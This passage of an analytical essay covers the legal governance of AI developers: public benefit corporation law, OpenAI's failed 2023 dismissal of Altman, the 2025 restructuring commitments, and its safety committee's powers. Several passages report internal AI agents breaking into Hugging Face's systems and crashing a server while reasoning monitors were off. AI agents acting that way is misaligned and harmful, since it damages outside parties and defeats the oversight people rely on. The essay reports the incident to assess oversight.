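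The ruling also protects outsiders who pressure a board. Stockholders can ordinarily sue an outsider who knowingly helps directors breach their duties. But section 365(b) treats protected directors as having met their duties, so the outsider has not helped with a breach. An investor or cloud provider that pushed a developer's board towards an early release would be protected in the same way as MPower's lenders were, although it could still face a separate claim over its own conduct.

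One dismissal does not settle the law. This was a trial court's decision on a weak complaint, and Gibson Dunn warns that a better-prepared case could be materially harder for directors to defeat. Cook pointed out twice that the plaintiffs had not used their right to ask for the company's internal records before suing. That right became less useful to others in 2025, when Delaware narrowed access to some corporate records, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the change in February 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework*). Without minutes and board papers, outsiders will struggle to prove what directors knew about a model.

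### What ordinary directors already owe

Much of this protection exists without a public benefit charter. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts don't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, without a conflict and on reasonable information. Plaintiffs who argue that directors were badly informed have to show gross negligence, which is far worse than an ordinary mistake.

Directors of ordinary corporations also have to watch for danger. Delaware's Court of Chancery said in *Caremark* (1996) that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. The state's Supreme Court strengthened that duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after contaminated ice cream killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The court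 let the suit proceed, reasoning that directors of a company that makes only ice cream must try to monitor whether the ice cream is safe.

Control over its models is about as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker, so a board with no way of hearing about failures of control would risk this kind of suit whether or not the company was a PBC. But directors only have to make a genuine effort, even if it fails. OpenAI had a safety committee when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so its directors would probably not be liable just because early warnings did not reach the right leaders.

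The oversight duty also places few limits on what directors decide once they are informed. If a board hears that a model might evade its safeguards, discusses the evidence and releases the model anyway, it has made a business judgment. But directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, including by releasing a model.

The ordinary duty of oversight is easier to enforce in one respect than the special duty to balance interests. The H2O casebook on corporate law notes that stockholders of an ordinary corporation don't need a minimum holding to bring a derivative suit. Section 367 sets its threshold only for suits about balancing, so someone with a single Anthropic share should be able to sue over a failure of oversight. Section 365(b) might not help the directors in such a case, because it protects decisions, and a board that never considered a danger has not made a decision about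 it. No court has tested that argument.

### What the form adds

PBC directors can treat the interests of people other than stockholders as ends in themselves. In an ordinary corporation, Cook explains, directors may consider those interests only as a means of increasing the company's value to stockholders.

Most cautious decisions don't need the extra freedom that a public benefit charter gives directors. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next big model by six weeks for safety reasons. The share price rose 15.9% that day. *Anthropic Aktie* reports that investors took the delay as a sign of strength, though the company had also just joined the MSCI world indexes, which obliges some funds to buy its shares. The directors of an ordinary corporation could have defended the same delay as good for the company's reputation.

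The PBC form matters when caution would clearly cost stockholders more than it could ever earn them. Permanently shelving a finished model might be such a case. Selling the company is a clearer one. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware case, directors of an ordinary corporation who decide to sell control of it must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that this duty does not apply to PBC directors, who must keep balancing all three interests. The board of an AI developer that is a PBC could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer with better safety practices. Cook left open whether courts should examine such a sale more closely than other decisions.

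The form therefore gives cautious directors legal protection but does not require them to choose safety. Two PBC boards could read the same troubling test results, and one might delay its model by six months while the other releases it the next day because it thinks the benefits to users outweigh the danger. If both boards were informed and free of conflicts, and neither decision was absurd, section 365(b) protects both. As the MPower ruling shows, the protection also covers directors who hand control to new owners. The directors of a developer that ran out of money could do the same, and investors who objected for the sake of the mission would face the same obstacles as MPower's stockholders.

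A PBC charter mainly gives the board more power relative to stockholders, who tend to dislike the form for that reason, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Whether this lowers the risk of losing control depends on who the directors are. In terms of the five conditions, the charter makes a cautious board somewhat more willing to act, but does very little to help it learn of a danger or get its orders obeyed.

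Existing companies offer little evidence of how PBC boards behave under strain. The listed ones, such as Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, and their mistakes can't do as much harm. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in the La Nación article that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

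### How a company leaves the form

A company can stop being a PBC by amending its charter. Delaware originally required the holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve this, but it removed that requirement from section 363 in 2020. The ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies, so the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Rewording the named benefit generally takes the same vote, so a company could also remain a PBC but delete a word like "responsibly" from its stated benefit.

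The 2020 law also made it easier for ordinary corporations to become PBCs. It removed the supermajority vote required to convert, along with objecting stockholders' right to have a court value their shares and the company buy them out. Veeva converted the following year. Because the law made leaving easier too, outsiders should be less confident that a developer will remain a PBC.

Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they could approve an exit from public benefit status under the ordinary majority rule without any other stockholder. A two-thirds rule would have required them to win about a third of the remaining votes. The board would still have to propose the change, and the trust elects most of the board. Public investors could not start or block the process.

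Section 363 still contains one safeguard, which bars a nonprofit corporation without stockholders from merging with a PBC. This rules out one simple way for a commercial company to absorb its nonprofit parent.

Elon Musk's xAI is the only leading AI developer known to have dropped its public benefit status, and it did so under Nevada law, not Delaware law. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, with the purpose of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". On paper, Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and publish a report on its public impact.

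xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to state filings described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI at the time. A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, later found the change in the records and accused xAI of using the status for publicity. Dailymotion's summary of CNBC's reporting adds that xAI never published an impact report, though it had been a benefit corporation for only about a year, so perhaps no more than one was due. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI.

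## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power?

Unlike most boards of public benefit corporations, the nonprofit board that controls OpenAI has had to act under pressure. On paper, it had nearly everything that supporters of such structures ask for. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were giving up their seats.

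### What the board had to work with

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Humanity can't sue to enforce that duty, so legally the directors owed their loyalty to the nonprofit's mission.

The OpenAI Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions.

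OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it would have judged for itself how close a rival was and whether that rival shared its values. The OpenAI Charter also stated that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, so leaders who wanted to keep racing could also have cited that. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside, according to index.vn, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift in emphasis to economic benefits.

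By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit. Any returns above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. TechCrunch calculated that someone who put in $10 million would reach this cap only after receiving $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the $500 million above the cap. If it earned $400 million, the nonprofit would get nothing from it.

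Fortune (2019) reported that later investors, including Microsoft, had different caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". With a cap of five times the investment, the same $10 million could return at most $50 million.

The cap on investors' returns was partly a safety measure. In an essay on its plans for AGI, OpenAI explained that unlimited returns could give it a reason to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. But in the early years, returns were too far below the limit of 100 times the original investment for the cap to restrain investors. A cap also limits only gains, so it doesn't reassure investors and employees who think they are about to lose everything, as many did in November 2023.

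The terms on control were stricter. OpenAI LP's primary legal obligation was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that they could lose some or all of their stake as a result, and this warning appeared in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the mission might conflict with investors' interests.

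The company grew larger than the one these terms described, from around 100 employees in 2019 to about 770 by late 2023. It relied on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in it in 2023, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### Five days in November 2023

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document of evidence for what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that removal became feasible only after several directors had left for other reasons and most of the remaining directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

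Four directors made the decision on Friday, November 17. They were Sutskever, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement contained no examples.

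The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Brockman quit in protest, and Murati moved to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023).

Talks over the weekend failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. The directors also met Anthropic's leaders to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The proposal resembled the OpenAI Charter's idea of joining forces with a safety-conscious rival, although it was prompted by a leadership crisis rather than the approach of AGI. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the merger talks soon ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

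On Monday, November 20, Microsoft became an alternative employer for OpenAI's staff. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would form a new AI research team at Microsoft, according to Tech Monitor (2023).

The same day, employees circulated a letter calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They demanded new directors and Altman's return, and warned that they might otherwise join the Microsoft team (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). About 500 people signed initially. The number passed 700 by the afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023) and reached 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023).

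According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the signatories also alleged that when executives urged the directors to resign, the directors replied that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever later recalled under oath that Toner had said something to that effect.

Sutskever himself signed the letter. He testified that without his change of mind "the company would be destroyed", as Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*. The other three directors held out until November 21, when the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined. The directors gave in while they still had all their legal powers. No court had ordered them out, and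 investors could not vote to remove them.

### What the review and the trial added

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The law firm concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had accurately described its reasons in public. But the lawyers found that Altman's conduct did not make removal necessary. In their view the directors had rushed, and had not warned key stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The directors had not expected to destabilize the company.

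WilmerHale also found that the decision arose from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development.

OpenAI did not release the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and the two directors who oversaw the review got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. Both facts are reasons for caution about the findings that favor Altman. The findings that favor the old board are more credible, because the new board had little to gain from them. After the review, the board gave Altman back his seat, added three other directors and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

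More evidence came out in 2026, when former insiders testified under oath at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the jury rejected (Tabios, 2026). McCauley said that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner described a pattern of behavior that included resisting the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026).

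Murati testified that Altman was at times deceptive and told different people opposite things. She still wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman attributed the dispute partly to "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

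Some of the testimony makes WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety less clear. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sutskever's document also covered this, but he has admitted under oath that he relied on Murati's account and does not know whether the model was reviewed.

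Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert witness. Asked to assume that the lawyer's version was true, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right regardless of who paid him, because a chief executive who misstates whether a harmless model needs review could do the same with a dangerous one.

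### Why the board lost

One explanation is that formal control is useless when staff and capital can leave. Obedience was the first of the five conditions to fail, when nearly all the employees refused to work for the board. The board's authority failed next, when the directors resigned under pressure, although nobody had changed the rules. In court, Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and described the plan to hire OpenAI's staff as a contingency, according to ABC7 News. Whatever Microsoft intended, its offer made the employees' threat to leave believable.

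If the staff had left, the condition about rivals would have failed too, because the same researchers would have built similar models at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation. Toner's reported remark is defensible in principle, because a charity shouldn't preserve a company that endangers its mission. But in this case, letting OpenAI collapse would mostly have moved the work to Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no say.

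The board's power still had some value. By resisting, the directors kept Altman and Brockman off the board at first and kept a seat for D'Angelo. Nobody knows how many employees would have left, since signing the letter carried little risk once almost everyone else had signed.

Another explanation is that the board had enough power but prepared badly. On this account people also stopped obeying the board, but a more skillful board might have prevented that. Murati's conduct is the best evidence. She shared the directors' main complaint, had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's document, and owed them her new job. If they couldn't keep her support for a weekend, they had little chance with 770 people who had seen only a short announcement. Sutskever has blamed the rush on the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

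The directors did have a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the document from Altman because he believed that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. But secrecy prevented the board from recruiting allies or checking its evidence. Much of the document came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people it named. Publishing the document that Friday might have won over some employees, but it would have exposed how little the board had verified. A discreet investigation by outside lawyers before the dismissal would probably have helped more than a longer announcement.

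The dispute can also be seen as one about candour rather than a dangerous model, which would make it only a partial test of the structure. On this view, the board lacked the knowledge it needed, because directors who can't trust the chief executive can't count on hearing about a danger in time. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with the board, according to Khaleej Times. The board was willing to act on its distrust, but that doesn't prove it would have halted a profitable model.

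Halting a model might have been easier than removing Altman. Employees would have kept their jobs and their leader, and the board could have shown them test results instead of asking them to trust its judgment of someone's character. But the models most worth stopping may be the ones that the value of employees' shares depends on. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, although he has said that in 2023 he was not worried about losing his equity.

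The three explanations are compatible. Poor preparation best explains why even sympathetic executives turned against the board, and Microsoft's offer explains why the directors couldn't wait for the anger to subside. In the earlier worked example, executives and staff had a 0.7 chance of obeying the board under a middling structure. One case isn't enough to determine that probability, but 0.7 looks too high for a board that surprises its staff and has a rich partner ready to hire them.

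### The pledge of computing power

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had made a safety promise that did not depend on the board. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that a new team under Sutskever and Jan Leike would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period.

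The pledge was smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge then came to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If OpenAI was using 400 units a year by 2025, the work would get little more than 1% of that year's total.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, so OpenAI could have given it 1% or 2% for three years and left the rest for the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

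Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it. Altman and Brockman responded that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model, and that it should put more emphasis on testing the models under development.

The failed dismissal may have made the team's position worse. Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power after November 2023, when it lost Sutskever, the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If the five are right, the board's attempt to protect the mission led to less safety research at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors also lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

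People who left OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet, because their exit agreements let the company take back their vested shares if they criticized it publicly. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

The computing pledge was not in OpenAI's charter, and neither the team nor the public could enforce it. The nonprofit board controlled the company and could have ordered executives to keep the pledge. But the directors would first have had to decide what the company owed, because OpenAI had never specified how much computing power it had "secured" or how much of the 20% was due each year. Adding the pledge to the charter with the same wording would not have solved this problem.

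## What did two states secure from OpenAI in 2025, and has it been kept?

After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had new members but kept all its legal powers. A year later, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to block this. After long negotiations, they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 in exchange for 20 commitments, which preserved the nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors and to intervene on safety. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has formally kept most of the commitments, but it has published too little to show whether the safety powers work.

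### How the nonprofit stayed in control

In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business with no cap on profits, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. In December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" its operations, while the nonprofit became a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder.

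OpenAI could not carry out this plan on its own authority, because the control it wanted to remove belonged to a charity. A charity has no stockholders to object if its directors give away something valuable, so state attorneys general can object on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

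Control of a leading AI developer was probably the most valuable asset OpenAI's nonprofit had. Either attorney general could have asked a court to stop the nonprofit from giving it up. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring while investors waited.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect the charity's assets. On May 5, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end nonprofit control. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. But ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

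The revised restructuring, which OpenAI calls a recapitalization, closed on October 28, 2025. Bonta had signed an agreement with OpenAI the day before, and Jennings issued a statement that she did not object.

### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

At closing, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion.

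These shares replaced the nonprofit's right to all profits above the investors' caps. Not For Private Gain estimates that the nonprofit directly owned only about 2% of the company under the old terms, so it would have received little if the company did moderately well and nearly everything if it became enormously profitable. The new terms give it an ordinary owner's share however well the company does.

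Suppose the caps would have limited everyone else to $2 trillion in total, a figure invented for illustration. If OpenAI ended up worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit's share would be worth about $20 billion under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI ended up worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit's share would be worth about $8 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. These figures ignore any later sale of new shares. The nonprofit therefore gained in the more likely outcomes but lost most of its claim in the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the caps.

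The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's stake at closing implies that the company was worth about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution. This is reasonable, because the warrant rewards very large gains and costs the Foundation nothing if the company does badly. A cap on profits, by contrast, limits the reward for very large gains. But the Foundation's directors can't keep its gains for themselves, and when they decide safety questions as members of the SSC, the Foundation's safety committee, they must ignore stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation is a stockholder, so that rule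 covers its stake and warrant.

The nonprofit lost power as well as a claim on profits. It used to manage the commercial company and could make any decision for it. Its main powers now are to choose directors, approve a few major corporate changes and intervene on safety and security. It also has no special right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could choose not to commercialize it. Not For Private Gain reports that this exclusion has ended.

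### Who can enforce the commitments?

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the detail on the commitments. It lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no fines and no automatic consequence for a breach. It applies only to its parties, so employees, customers and members of the public probably can't sue under it. Delaware secured nearly the same commitments, so its attorney general could act if California's did not want to.

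The table lists the commitments that matter most for loss of control. The memorandum names a court but no penalties, so the last column is an inference about what each party could ask for.

| Commitment | Who can use it | Likely remedy for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's Class N shares let it appoint and remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board | The Foundation or an attorney general asks a court to uphold the rights of the shares |
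| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Nobody has to invoke it; it binds directors at all times | The Foundation replaces the directors; an attorney general can sue if it fails to act |
| The SSC can require mitigations or halt a release | The SSC | The Foundation enforces its contract with the company, or an attorney general sues |
| The SSC's chair can attend company board meetings and receives the board's information | The chair | A court orders access |
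| At least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | The Foundation's board, which fills the seats | An attorney general asks a court to order compliance |
| Senior company staff meet California's attorney general quarterly, and Foundation directors do so twice a year | The attorney general | A court orders the meetings, or the attorney general issues a subpoena |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The attorney general, who can investigate after receiving notice | An attorney general asks a court to block the change |

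The Foundation's strongest power comes from its Class N shares, which its board can choose to give up. California would probably receive notice first, since giving them up would change who controls the company. But Bonta couldn't block the change himself and would have to persuade a judge to stop it.

Stockholders other than the Foundation also have some power over directors. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove a company director, though these other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They held 74% of the company at closing, so removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would take about nine-tenths of their shares, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would appoint the replacement, so investors could remove a cautious director more easily than they could install a compliant one.

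The 21-day notice doesn't count as filed if information is missing, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But three weeks is very little time compared with the year the original review took. An attorney general could prepare a lawsuit in that time, but probably couldn't work out whether a complicated deal was fair.

The memorandum also requires the company to publish the 2018 OpenAI Charter as a description of the principles it will use to pursue its mission. The Charter includes a promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the publication requirement one of the key concessions, but Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation.

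### What counts as a safety decision?

The mission-only clause gives attorneys general a way to influence decisions that public benefit corporation law leaves to directors and stockholders. The attorneys general supervise the Foundation, and the Foundation chooses the company's board. If the company's directors put revenue ahead of safety and the Foundation kept them in office, an attorney general could argue that the Foundation's own directors had failed in their duty.

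Proving this would be difficult, because a director who wants to release a risky model can appeal to the mission by arguing that people will benefit from it or that revenue will pay for research. To win, the state would need emails, minutes or testimony showing that directors had considered investors' returns.

The clause on "safety and security issues" protects a cautious decision only if somebody first recognizes that safety is at stake, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it puts in that category. Releasing a model with dangerous abilities surely qualifies. Cutting the computing power for safety research probably should, but a company could call it a budget decision. A contract that commits OpenAI to years of payments for data centers could make a future pause very expensive, yet the board might treat it as ordinary business. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the clause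 for not explicitly covering lobbying.

Of the 11 OpenAI Foundation directors who apply the clause, nine also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. To remove a company director, the other two would need at least four of those nine to form a majority. The memorandum requires annual training to remind directors who serve on both boards that their duties are to the mission, and one of the trainers is the company's own chief compliance officer.

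OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This concern has some merit, since separate boards could get worse information or fight over ordinary business, and the old board's isolation from the company contributed to its defeat in 2023. But if the same people approve a commercial plan on one board and review its safety on the other, the second vote may add little.

### Can the SSC stop a dangerous model?

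OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024 to make recommendations, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member (OpenAI (2024)). That September it became an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman.

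Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. He and Kolter attend the company's board meetings only as observers. If the rest of the committee hasn't changed, the other three members, a majority of the SSC, are still company directors as well. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo owns part of Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California.

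**Training and internal use.** The SSC oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", which on a natural reading includes training. But the most severe measure in the memorandum is halting a release. The company also promised to sign a contract giving the SSC an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. If starting a training run or an internal test is such an action, the SSC can refuse it.

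Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution defining the SSC's authority is public. This gap is serious because an internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, covers models that the company uses only internally. It also commits OpenAI to stop development when a model reaches a "critical" level of capability in certain areas. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the framework didn't mention the SSC's power to stop a deployment.

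In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European code of practice. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking this policy, but it mostly applies to models that people outside the company can use. The stricter rules on internal models therefore have less legal force.

Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally requested delays to models. He said that its questions or requests for data had led to delays in many other cases, and that it had met no resistance. This is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than approve what executives have already decided. It does not show which models were involved, how long the delays lasted, how serious the concerns were, or what would happen if executives refused to wait.

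On June 27, responders at OpenAI linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing on July 7. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. About 700 agents went on to take part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Each of those dates was a chance to halt the work, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about the problems in time. Kolter has the right to see what the company's board sees, plus any further information it receives about safety. That right helps only if staff tell the board about problems, and in this case even leaders closer to the work missed the warning signs. The SSC's only publicly known role was to oversee the review afterwards.

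**Pauses after the intrusion.** In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks under its Preparedness Framework, because it had judged that its unreleased Astra model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for longer. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which the company said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

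These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI can stop training when its leaders want to. It is not publicly known whether the SSC ordered them, approved them or only heard about them. If executives acted on their own initiative, the pauses don't test the SSC's power, which matters most when executives want to continue.

Christiano's appointment makes the committee more likely to recognize a danger and act on it. In his September *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A member who holds that view and knows how these models work should be hard to reassure with weak evidence.

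Christiano is only one part-time member of a part-time committee. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. If the committee still has three other members, they could outvote him and Kolter.

### The September 2026 compliance review

Not For Private Gain, whose reviewers come from two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, checked all 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI as compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more. It listed three as potential breaches, one as partly kept, one as uncertain and two as not yet due.

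The eight presumptions are as revealing as the three potential breaches because they show where public evidence is missing. For example, nobody has published anything about regular meetings between OpenAI's leaders and the attorneys general, so the reviewers assumed that they take place. The reviewers also assumed that the contract giving the SSC its approval right is in force, although OpenAI has not disclosed it. The attorneys general may know much more, but the public has to trust them to notice a breach and act on it.

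The reviewers' three potential breaches vary in strength:

- **The mission-only clause.** The reviewers cite the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. These are strong evidence of poor monitoring, but poor monitoring doesn't prove that directors considered investors' profits. A board that thought only about the mission could have made the same mistakes.
- **Resources for the nonprofit.** The company must supply the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs. The reviewers found no public sign that anyone works full time on overseeing the company for the Foundation, although it has hired people to make grants. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, its own judgment prevails. A shortage of staff would therefore mean either that its directors had not asked for more or that the company had refused a binding request.
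- **Independent directors.** Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI meets the requirement for an independent majority on a narrow definition. But most directors have business ties to OpenAI or investments in the industry. The two who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's judgment.

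The complaint about resources is the most worrying for loss of control, because five part-time directors can't inspect training runs themselves. Without their own staff, they depend on the executives they oversee to tell them what has gone wrong. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, not giving a full account of the nonprofit's duties. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can overrule the company on safety.

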